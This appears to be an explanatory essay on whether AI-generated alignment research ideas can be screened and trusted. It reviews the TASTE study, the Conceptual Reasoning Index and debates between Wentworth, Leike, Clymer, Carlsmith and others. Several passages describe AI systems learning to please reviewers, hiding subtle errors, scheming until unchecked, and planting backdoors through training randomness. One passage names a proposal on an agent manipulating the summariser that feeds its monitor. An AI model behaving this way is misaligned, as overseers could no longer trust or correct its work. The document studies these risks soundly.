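Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical language-model idea and 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher, and reported how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four for discussion.

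Baig and colleagues checked whether each researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
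| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Working alone, these researchers agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only on the judgements that researchers felt strongly about afterwards, which made up roughly a fifth of the total. Ten minutes may be enough to form a sound opinion about a few proposals, and talking to a colleague may help people recognise which ones. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion probably added something beyond combining their scores. However, the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, more than half of which involved one researcher's judgements.

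### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

- The researchers expected different experimental results, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new cases (23%).
- They gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty (21%).
- One of them had misread the proposal (17%).
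- One of them didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%).
- Both found the text confusing (6%).
- It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question (5%).
- The rest had other causes (19%).

A model sorted the disagreements by cause, so the percentages are rough, but they are useful because different causes have different remedies. Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and unfamiliar literature together account for 37% of the disagreements, and a team could reduce all of these with clearer proposals, more time and a literature search. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about expected results. If one researcher supports a proposal and another rejects it because they expect opposite outcomes from the same technique, a small test of that technique may be more useful than another hour of debate.

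Disagreements about what makes a project valuable are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because she saw it as a simple first step that the field needed, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other but kept their original rankings.

All of these proposals were for empirical work, so *TASTE* provides no direct evidence on whether purely conceptual proposals are harder to judge. They may be, because researchers would still disagree about what matters but would have no experiment to settle the questions of fact.

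### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which were good. To see what agreement can reveal, suppose that one proposal in a pair really is better, and that two judges each pick it with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

An agreement rate of 68% would then imply that each judge is right 80% of the time, and even 53% would imply about 62%. This is encouraging because judges can be noticeably better than chance even when they seem to hardly agree.

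But the formula gives the same answer for *a* and 1 − *a*, so judges who pick the worse proposal 80% of the time also agree 68% of the time. A field could easily share a mistaken theory of which projects matter, and its members would then agree because they were making the same mistake. The judges are also unlikely to be independent. All ten came from either one research centre or one fellowship programme for safety researchers, and people who have read the same papers tend to miss the same things.

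This is a practical concern. In Wen, Si and colleagues' study, where predictions could be checked against results, experts did no better than chance at picking good ideas.

### How models compared with researchers

To test models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a strong preference after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers in other discussion pairs matched the preference 77% of the time.

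In the standard test, a model reads both proposals and predicts which one the researcher preferred. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, Kimi K3 scored 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance and the other models can't be distinguished from chance. Thinking for longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

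The human figure is also uncertain. It could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs the team happened to remove. A more usual measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those 40 pairs, agreement among researchers falls to 70% and Fable 5 rises to 62%, which halves the gap. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences used as correct answers, so a model that scored 100% would mainly be matching those two people's preferences.

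Readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers in *TASTE* could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. A member of the *TASTE* team replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web, so both may have performed below their best.

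Some of the models' errors came from considering how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions told judges to ignore this and consider only the proposal's quality, but models often failed to do so when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

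The team also asked models to compare proposals on one quality at a time. The models' ratings of novelty matched the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51 for five leading models. But the models' own preferences had little connection with their novelty ratings. They closely followed the models' ratings of importance, which barely matched the researchers' preferences. The models could therefore rate a quality that tracked the researchers' preferences, but they gave it little weight in their own. Without results from the proposals, we can't tell whether this is a flaw in the models or the researchers give novelty too much weight.

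### Two AI proposals in a real selection round

In December 2025, the *TASTE* team entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the selectors didn't know that a model had written any of the proposals.

The team had generated 40 proposals on AI control with an earlier set-up. One member read them all and picked three, and the other two members chose the best two of those. They adjusted the format and lightly edited the style. One proposal, on whether changing the format of a model's reasoning makes the reasoning more faithful, ranked last overall. The other, on whether an AI agent can manipulate the system that summarises its reasoning for a monitor, came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that either was AI-written.

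Baig and colleagues conclude from this trial and the scores in their main study that one round of effort with a model, followed by human selection, can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to human ones when reviewers spend up to 30 minutes on each and don't know its origin. They attribute this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to models' real ability to write good proposals.

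The trial alone is only weak evidence for this. If the selectors had ranked the proposals at random, at least one of the two AI proposals would have finished in the top half three times out of four. The result also depends on the three people who chose those two from 40, so it doesn't show what a typical AI proposal is worth. It does give a small reason for caution about human screening, since the selectors ranked one of the two last. Either the team that chose it or the selectors misjudged it, and nobody has carried it out to see which.

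In the main study, 150 of the 1,071 ratings were a 4 or a 5, where 4 meant the level of a research fellow on a good day, and 145 were a 1. So after heavy filtering by AI graders, about one rating in seven put a proposal at a level the programme might want. Because the researchers agreed so little, probably fewer than one in seven proposals would be put at that level by most of them.

### Judging an argument instead of a whole idea

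People may find it easier to judge one argument about an idea than the idea as a whole. The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) depends on this assumption. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built it at Redwood Research with Anthropic to measure how well models reason about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

The largest part of the index is a dataset called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as AI risk, ethics and decision theory, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated each argument's *centrality* (how important the point it attacks is to the position) and *strength* (how successfully it attacks that point). They also rated whether the argument's claims were correct, how clear it was, how much of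 it was irrelevant and whether it stuck to one issue, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give an example about whether facts alone can imply a moral duty. The position text claims that they can, as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
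3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this objection between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it devastating. Another critic objects that the second premise is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The three raters scored this objection between 0.95 and 1.

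The raters could agree on these scores without agreeing about whether facts can ever imply duties. In a separate test, four to six people rated 52 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one argument despite holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. The LMCA raters agreed much more than the *TASTE* researchers did on whole proposals, but they were a small group of colleagues with a detailed rubric and far more time to talk.

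### How the index scores models

A model rates the same arguments, and its LMCA score depends on how well its overall ratings match the experts'. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the published score as the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100. This correlation measures how closely the two sets rise and fall together, so a model loses no points for rating every argument 0.2 too high. Because human ratings contain some noise, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

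The earlier paper explains why a simpler measure, squared error, could mislead. Squared error penalises large misses most heavily, and only a few leading models beat a rule that gave every argument the average score of just over 0.3. The paper instead compares pairs of objections to the same position. The loss is zero if a model ranks the pair in the same order as the expert, and if it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the expert's two scores. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. On another measure, which combined several of the qualities, three human raters differed from the main rater by 0.14 to 0.16, and GPT-5 by about 0.21.

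LMCA makes up 60% of the CRI, and two other tests make up 20% each. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Epoch AI puts the score for guessing at 40%, and Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

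Each part of the index runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, but an ideal judge would score about 91 overall because the LMCA ratings are noisy. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues report that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

### What a high score on arguments shows

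A model that does well on LMCA can often tell a good objection from a bad one, at least by the standards of the people who rated the arguments. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so those standards are largely hers. Models may also have picked up on superficial clues. Cooper and colleagues warn that language models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak arguments, while the team's own long arguments are almost always strong. A judge could therefore get a respectable score by recognising who wrote each argument.

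High scores on the other two tests support narrower conclusions. A model or person can be consistent and still be wrong, although inconsistency is a good reason to distrust either. The decision-theory questions have agreed answers, which is unusual for conceptual research.

Judging an argument is also different from judging whether a project deserves months of work. Opus 5 had the best score on the CRI but predicted only 51% of the researchers' preferences in the standard *TASTE* test. That rose to 62% when the team asked the model for its own opinion instead of a prediction about a particular researcher, so the gap between the two results may partly reflect what the model was asked. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a project can be worthwhile despite a correct and central objection, and a proposal that nobody can fault may still be about something unimportant.

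The research team with the honesty idea could apply this distinction by asking a model for the strongest objections to its claim that honesty on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. A second model, or a person, could then rate each objection for centrality and strength. Asking a model to rate the claim itself from 1 to 5 might tell the team little. The objection that every question in the team's tests has an answer key should rate highly on both criteria, so the team would know where to look next without anyone having judged the idea as a whole.

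### What screening can support today

Present methods are probably good enough to choose which ideas a team looks at first, since that doesn't require very accurate screening. Suppose the scores of good and bad ideas follow normal curves of equal width, and a judge shown one good idea and one bad one picks the good one 60% of the time. That judge can pass 57% of the good ideas and 43% of the bad ones. The difference is 14 percentage points, and the earlier invented example needed only three. However, Fable 5's 60% is its rate of agreement with researchers, and its rate of picking ideas that work might be higher or lower.

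When an agent can test ideas quickly, a team may do better skipping most of the screening. In Anthropic's August study, a method took about half an hour to train on one chip, little more than the combined 20 minutes that two *TASTE* researchers spent on a proposal. Testing also gives a benchmark result instead of an opinion. With thousands of past results, a team could train a model to predict future results, as Wen, Si and colleagues did, and save computing time for the more promising methods.

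Screening would save the most effort on projects that take people months, but its accuracy is least certain there. If a team has to choose among such projects, the *TASTE* results favour having two people discuss each proposal and acting mainly on the judgements they still feel strongly about. For the other four fifths of judgements, a low score is a poor reason to reject an idea permanently. The team could look at why its members disagree and, if they expect different results from the same technique, run a small test to see which result occurs.

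A research programme could also test its own screening by recording every proposal's score at selection and comparing the scores with what the projects achieved a year later. It would have to give a few places by lottery to low-ranked proposals, because if it funded only its favourites, it would never learn what it had missed. Reserving three of 30 places would take a tenth of the budget. So few projects would take several years to reveal much, and somebody would still have to judge which had succeeded. That judgement could draw on experimental results for empirical projects, but would again depend on expert opinion for conceptual ones.

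## The argument that an unchecked idea is worth nothing

Falling back on expert opinion makes sense only if the experts can tell good work from bad. Some critics doubt that anyone can do this for the hardest parts of alignment. They argue that if people can't distinguish a good idea from a bad one that sounds just as convincing, receiving the good one leaves them no better off.

### Clients who can't judge the work

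Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody could draw them, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who ask AI to solve alignment will resemble this client. His argument runs roughly as follows:

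1. People who couldn't do a piece of intellectual work themselves usually can't tell whether somebody else has done it well.
2. They therefore tend to get work that looks good to them, and they often don't notice when it is bad.
3. Nobody understands how to align AI that is much smarter than people, so anyone who hands that job to an AI system is this kind of client.
4. By default, then, outsourcing alignment research to AI will fail, and the people doing it won't realise.

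Clients need some expertise even to choose an expert. Wentworth quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who argues that a car company run by people with bad taste can't fix its ugly cars by hiring a great designer, because its managers wouldn't recognise one. The equivalent choice with AI is which behaviour to prompt for or reward in training.

Wentworth illustrates the danger with a person who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague looks inside the model and finds no attempt to deceive, because the model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss therefore trusts the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

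Ordinary engineering can succeed despite a lot of ignorance because engineers can see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth describes an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. The pilots could hardly overlook the problem, but a client who doesn't know that the work has failed has no reason to fix it.

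Wentworth's conclusion is weaker than the claim that unchecked ideas are worth nothing. He expects these failures by default but doesn't consider them certain, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he gives a significant probability that people will successfully outsource most alignment work. He also thinks that a client who understands a little more usually gets better results, even without becoming an expert. He therefore mainly advises people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment before handing them over.

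Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned with how developers train the AI. He imagines Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, holding an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about AI. The judges keep awarding the prize to writers who say the risk is even smaller than the funder thought. He asks how anyone could train an AI on those verdicts and get better opinions than the judges already have. The obvious result would be an AI that writes reassuring essays.

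Wentworth's client can get bad results from an honest expert, simply by misunderstanding him. Yudkowsky's judges produce a bad expert by rewarding one.

### Work that people outsource successfully

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Jonathan Paulson objects that the argument proves far too much, because most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced work. No single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner, yet companies make both. He thinks this is possible because people can very often be confident that work is right without being able to do it themselves. He compares using an AI system's idea to reading a paper from another laboratory, which could be irrelevant, wrong or even malicious, but could also contain an insight the reader would have struggled to find.

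Wentworth answers that successful outsourcing usually has another explanation. The client could have done that piece of the work, only wanted to keep up appearances, or bought a standardised product whose makers other experts can judge. He guesses that Steve Jobs could have done almost any piece of the iPhone's design and that his successor, Tim Cook, could not. He considers this a major reason Apple hasn't had a comparable success since. He also expects Boeing's planes to be "wildly suboptimal". Even if he is right, those planes still carry passengers across oceans, so his reply supports the view that ignorant clients get worse work, but not that they get nothing.

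Anyone can see whether an airliner flies. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argues that a non-expert can outsource a project if its success is easy to see, the non-expert can offer a large enough reward, and experts exist who could do it. John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, without knowing how to design a rocket. Wentworth roughly accepts this. But people can't see whether alignment has succeeded the way they can see a moon landing, and DirectedEvolution agrees that this is the hard part.

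DirectedEvolution then suggests that people might at least be able to judge proposed *methods* of verification. Wentworth compares this to the client in the sketch hiring somebody to check the line-drawing, and then checking that person's plan for doing so, instead of learning about lines and colours. He thinks she would do better to try drawing the lines herself.

Their exchange ends with a more modest example. An AI system can propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and look for flaws in them. If the contest that once invited such solutions were still running, DirectedEvolution could enter the AI's proposals, and the judges would examine them as they did human ones. Wentworth replied that he now saw the point and raised no further objection. Using the AI's ideas as leads in this way requires no more trust in the AI than the judges had in a stranger.

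A story about Wentworth's uncle suggests where this stops working. The uncle, who is in the septic business, paid somebody to write a simple app for keeping track of customers, and it turned out slow and buggy. He noticed this without knowing how to program, but he couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent, and he had limited money to spend. With AI, another attempt would cost little. If he kept ordering new versions, he would probably end up with a fast app, but he might never get a secure one, because he wouldn't notice a security hole.

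### Easier to check than to produce

Leike has made the fullest case that checking is easier than producing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote while at OpenAI, he argues that if this is true of alignment, researchers can make much faster progress by letting AI write proposals and spending their own time on evaluation. He gives examples from many fields:

- Computer scientists know of many puzzles whose solutions they can check quickly but can't find quickly.
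- Spectators can usually tell who is winning a football match, though few of them could play in it.
- Shoppers can compare smartphones much more easily than they could build a better one.
- Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

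The last example is the closest to alignment research, but the 77% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would have agreed 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Leike adds that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, which is better evidence that they could recognise good work. But the committees could agree and still be wrong, and the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed much less about alignment proposals. Leike says his examples only suggest that the principle holds for alignment.

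He also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine. Shops sell a lot of poor nutritional supplements because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them.

Wentworth thinks these exceptions are normal. In his 2024 post, he predicts that if he researched things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the things, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects AI-written alignment research to have hidden faults for the same reason. He thinks Paul Christiano, who developed several early proposals for delegating work to AI, is far too optimistic about how easily people can verify solutions.

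One of Christiano's defenders replies that Wentworth attacks the claim that checking is *easy*, when Christiano's claim is that checking is *easier than producing*. The refrigerator's hidden faults would count against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator were easier than finding them.

Checking a plan can be easier than writing one and still take more time than a team has. Suppose that writing a sound safety plan takes 10,000 hours of expert work and checking one takes 1,000. A team with 1,000 hours should spend them checking an AI's plan rather than writing its own. A team with 100 hours can't do either. If it approves the plan after 100 hours because checking is easier than writing, it is relying on a plan that it hasn't checked.

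Leike similarly distinguishes his principle from a much stronger version, in which people can recognise every good alignment proposal, or at least never accept a bad one. Never accepting a bad proposal matters more, because a team that rejects too many good ones can use more computing power to generate others. He thinks the stronger version is probably false, but he is generally optimistic that people *with AI assistance* will be able to evaluate alignment research better than they could produce it.

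Even the weaker version may fail if the author wants to hide something. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that plants a secret vulnerability in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will read the training code and find nothing wrong. Reviewers also can't limit themselves to methods they understand well, as an honest author can. If they suspect that code is dangerous, they can't safely run it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

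He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because somebody who solved the problem would have no way to convince anyone else. Some critics reply that people reviewing a colleague's work also rely on the colleague's honesty. A human proposal may contain mistakes, but probably nobody has optimised it to look sound when it isn't. Other critics worry that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. One critic compares alignment with cryptography and guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Despite that effort, nobody has proved that AES is secure.

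The usual reply is that people can recognise an attack on a cipher much more easily than they can invent one. That seems right, and it supports using AI systems to find flaws, but the cipher's users still don't know how many attacks remain.

### The counting argument

Some critics have made a numerical argument against delegation. Leike had proposed that, instead of solving all of alignment themselves, people could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system just good enough to make more progress on alignment than they can. The critics ask what such a system would produce if it aimed only for approval.

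There are 2^10,000 possible texts that are 10,000 bits long, or roughly 200 words. Suppose that 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, that 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those proposals are correct. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to expect that far fewer texts both look right and are right than look right, because being right is a demanding additional condition.

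A system that picked a promising proposal at random would then be right once in 2^100 attempts. A trillion attempts would have less than one chance in 10^18 of including a correct proposal.

Longer reviews would help, but not enough. One version of the argument suggests how many proposals might survive as a top researcher spends more time on each:

| Length of review | Proposals that survive | Share that are correct |
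|---|---|---|
| Quick rating during training | 2^300 | 1 in 2^200 |
| One day | 2^250 | 1 in 2^150 |
| One month | 2^200 | 1 in 2^100 |
| Five years | 2^150 | 1 in 2^50 |

After five years of review, only about one surviving proposal in a quadrillion would be correct.

The obvious reply is that the same calculation applies to people. Most of the texts a person could write that would look like good alignment research are also wrong, yet people sometimes get things right. They follow evidence, notice contradictions and drop ideas that fail, which leads them to a tiny and unusual subset of persuasive texts instead of a random choice among them. The critic who supplied the numbers accepts this and agrees that a system following the process of the most truthful human researchers would be good enough.

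Suppose somebody asks a calculator to multiply two ten-digit numbers and gets a 20-digit answer. If she checks only the first two digits and the last two, 10^16 different answers would pass, and all but one of them are wrong. She can still trust the calculator, because it multiplies the numbers and doesn't pick an answer that would pass her check.

AI proposals may therefore still have value despite the count, but looking promising is very weak evidence of that value unless people also know something about how the system came up with the proposal. People know fairly well how they and their colleagues come up with ideas, but they know less about how an AI system does, because its written reasoning might not be what produced the answer.

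Experiments also suggest that current systems don't choose at random from ideas that sound good. The agents in Anthropic's August study found working methods with about 150 attempts per failure. They would have found none if the share of methods that work had been anything like one in 2^100. But those agents worked towards a benchmark rather than a reviewer's approval, so their success is weak evidence about systems whose developers reward them for persuading people.

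### Choosing among ideas and training for approval

Such a reward could change the result for the invented team whose moderate screening gained it 7.34 hours per idea. In that example, the AI system learns nothing from the team's choices, so its bad ideas don't become harder to spot.

Suppose the developers then train the system on those choices, rewarding it whenever the team likes an idea, until 90% of its good ideas and 90% of its bad ones pass. If the share of good ideas is still 2%, screening is now useless, and the team loses half an hour per idea, as it would by tossing a coin. The team loses only time, because its 20-hour tests still catch the bad ideas. If it skipped the tests and relied on whatever passed screening, 98% of the ideas it relied on would be bad.

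Training might also make the ideas better. If the share of good ones rose to 5%, the team would gain 26.5 hours per idea, even though its screening no longer worked. The effect depends on whether the system learns to produce good ideas or just ideas this team likes, and the team can't find out which by counting the ideas it likes.

If engineers trained a network to multiply but rewarded it only for getting the first two and last two digits of each answer right, it might learn multiplication, or it might learn a shortcut for those four digits and fill in the rest with nonsense. Someone who checked only those four digits couldn't tell which it had learned.

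One suggested way around this is to train a model to imitate existing alignment research. Imitation doesn't reward the model for fooling a reviewer, though it also gives the model no particular incentive to do better than the researchers it copies. A team that never trains a model on its own verdicts still doesn't fully escape the problem, because it gets its ideas from chat models that developers have already trained partly on human preferences, which rewards answers that please people. OpenAI used around 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early example.

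### Rewarding good reasoning

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) sums up Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They worry that if people train an AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves, it will repeat their bad opinions back to them. Clymer recalls a 2021 dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, in which both made reasonable points and onlookers couldn't tell who was right. AI-written research might leave its readers in the same position.

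Clymer's answer is to reward the way a system changes its mind, so that the people grading it don't need to know the right conclusion. In outline:

1. Developers give AI agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. How student-loan policy affects university enrolment would be suitable, but whether to legalise guns would not.
2. Graders score how well the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
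3. Developers train several agents under slightly different conditions, so that they don't all share one grader's biases.
4. They test the agents on results that they have kept out of the training data. For example, agents that have seen nothing from after 2020 could try to rediscover the main findings of the next few years.
5. When a hard question comes up, such as whether to deploy a new model, the agents do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, and developers adopt their combined answer.

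Clymer thinks developers should defer to even imperfect agents if those agents reach better conclusions than people would have reached on their own.

He says this requires agents that mostly try to do their job from the start and continue to do so as their work becomes too complex for people to grade. An agent that wants human approval, or one that is scheming, could behave exactly as the graders hope and then stop doing so when nobody can check.

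Critics who replied to Clymer doubt that grading the reasoning avoids the original difficulty. Training would produce reasoning that *looks* careful, and ranking it by how careful it really is would take time and expertise. One critic also complains that Clymer treats "slop" as simply bad work, when the word means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Another objection is that an agent must not be able to tell original research from tasks that people know how to grade. To prevent this, developers might have to withhold so much knowledge that the agent would be of little use.

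That last objection seems the most serious. Developers can only test with post-2020 findings they already know, so these tests have the same limit as the honesty team's questions with answer keys. Clymer's proposal may still be an improvement, because people seem to judge individual arguments more reliably than whole ideas, but it leaves the last step untested.

### Automating checkable work first

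Carlsmith responds to this problem by proposing a different order of work. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, whose results people can judge fairly well. They would then use a huge amount of the automated labour to improve the methods for judging everything else. The automated researchers could run experiments on debates between AI systems, study how behaviour on gradable tasks carries over to other tasks, and build better tools for looking inside models and catching models that scheme. Developers would depend on AI for conceptual research only after this work.

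He also expects commercial pressure to help. A company that wants AI to cure cancer, or to design better AI, needs ways to evaluate work that lacks clear criteria, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. He warns that these methods might arrive too late, and that standards good enough for cancer research might be too low for controlling a superintelligent system.

How far the first stage would speed up alignment depends on how much of the work is checkable. If AI made a share *a* of the work take no time, the whole would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require *a* to be 80%, and a tenfold one 90%. One commenter on Clymer's post thinks that cheap AI systems without any interesting ideas could plausibly achieve such speed-ups in safety work by carrying out machine-learning tasks that take about a week. A critic replies that the share would have to exceed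 90%, because researchers would spend time explaining tasks, absorbing the details and correcting mistakes. He also doubts that such tasks make up most of the route to a real understanding of intelligence. The two disagree about what alignment research mostly consists of, and neither can point to a measurement that would settle the question.

A different objection is that checkable research already depends on conceptual judgement. A critic of Carlsmith's plan gives the example of looking up how long brain cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals. He found one measurement of about one millisecond and another of about ten. A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both, get the same two numbers, and perhaps conclude that biology is messy. The critic's explanation is that one experiment rested on a false assumption about what it was measuring, since the chemical may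 clear the gap between the cells well before they have reabsorbed it. Repeating the experiments would not have suggested this. He expects that some empirical alignment research is also measuring the wrong thing.

Carlsmith agrees that somebody has to think of the explanation. But he says that once an AI system has proposed it, people can probably test it, which is enough to make it empirical by his definition. If the explanation is right, a more direct measurement of reabsorption should show it.

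The critic isn't satisfied, because people can check an insight that a system offers but not whether it has left others out. If he asks a model whether a paper is missing some key idea, he can usually check an idea it names, but he can't check an answer that the paper looks good. He says language models already fail to mention conceptual confusions in his work. Carlsmith replies that this is a general difficulty in getting AI systems to do their best, and that developers face it whenever they ask for something like a better network design. This is a fair answer to the claim that alignment is uniquely hard to automate, but it doesn't make the missing ideas easier to find.

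Carlsmith's plan could also go wrong without scheming. Another reader points out that a system might learn what *looks* like good alignment research to people, score well on every problem people can grade, and then fail on the harder problems developers wanted it for.

### What the argument means for leads

How much Wentworth's premises matter depends on what a team does with an idea. Clients' inability to judge expert work is a serious problem for a company that approves a safety plan after reading it. It matters much less to a team looking for leads, which can judge them mostly by experiment.

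Wentworth's premise that failures go unnoticed matters in both cases, because a plausible error that survives every test will look like a success. If no available test covers some part of an idea, the team is back in the position of Wentworth's client for that part, however many experiments it has run on the rest.

If the counting argument's numbers were right, it would also rule out using unchecked ideas as leads, because a chance of one in 2^100 is too low to justify even a test that takes very little effort. The case for leads depends on AI systems having good ideas at some reasonable rate, and the evidence for that comes from problems where answers can be scored. Yudkowsky's point about training is a weaker objection to leads, because a model that has learned to please its judges wastes the time of a team that tests its ideas but may badly mislead a team that relies on them.

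Ignorance also limits which tests a team thinks to run. Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more, and an AI system's objection can help with that if the team can confirm it for itself.

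## How unchecked ideas can do harm

Bowkis and colleagues argue that unchecked ideas can do worse than waste a team's time, by convincing people that a problem is solved when it isn't. A company can hold back its next model if it knows it can't make the model safe, but it sees no reason to if it wrongly thinks it has succeeded.

They consider a plan for handing alignment research to AI in stages. People first confirm that an initial agent isn't scheming. That agent helps them study its successor, the successor helps with the one after it, and so on towards superintelligence, with people doing less of the work each time. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment of the next system. The argument against this plan runs as follows:

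1. An assessment must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, chiefly deciding how much the results on proxies reveal and combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another.
3. People make systematic errors on these tasks, so both their own research and that of AI systems trained on their judgements will contain errors that nobody notices.
4. Such errors will probably be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research.
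5. Trial and error, which corrects mistakes in most fields, may not correct these before a company deploys a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that an AI system deliberately sabotages the research, so their argument applies even to systems that are trying to help.

The plan also needs every round to succeed. If each assessment had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong assessment in ten generations would be nearly 10%.

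### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for their fourth step. The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems to win human approval more intensively than any human researcher is trained to, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and a batch of AI-written papers contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. The reviewers find 82 errors and miss 18. Developers then train the system on the reviewers' verdicts, and the obvious errors fall to 10. If the number of subtle errors stays at 10, the reviewers miss only 10 errors in total, and the papers have improved. If the system has instead learned to make 30 subtle errors, the reviewers miss 28. They would find 10 errors in the first case and 12 in the second, so they could hardly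 tell the two apart. Optimising against reviewers' verdicts therefore does harm only if it makes missed errors more common, and reviewers can't tell whether it has from a fall in the number of errors they detect.

Models can also change their writing to suit a reviewer. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to anticipate criticism can alter its claims before any reviewer sees them, and that an evaluator may prefer the altered text. It points out that the resulting scores are not evidence that the claims are better supported.

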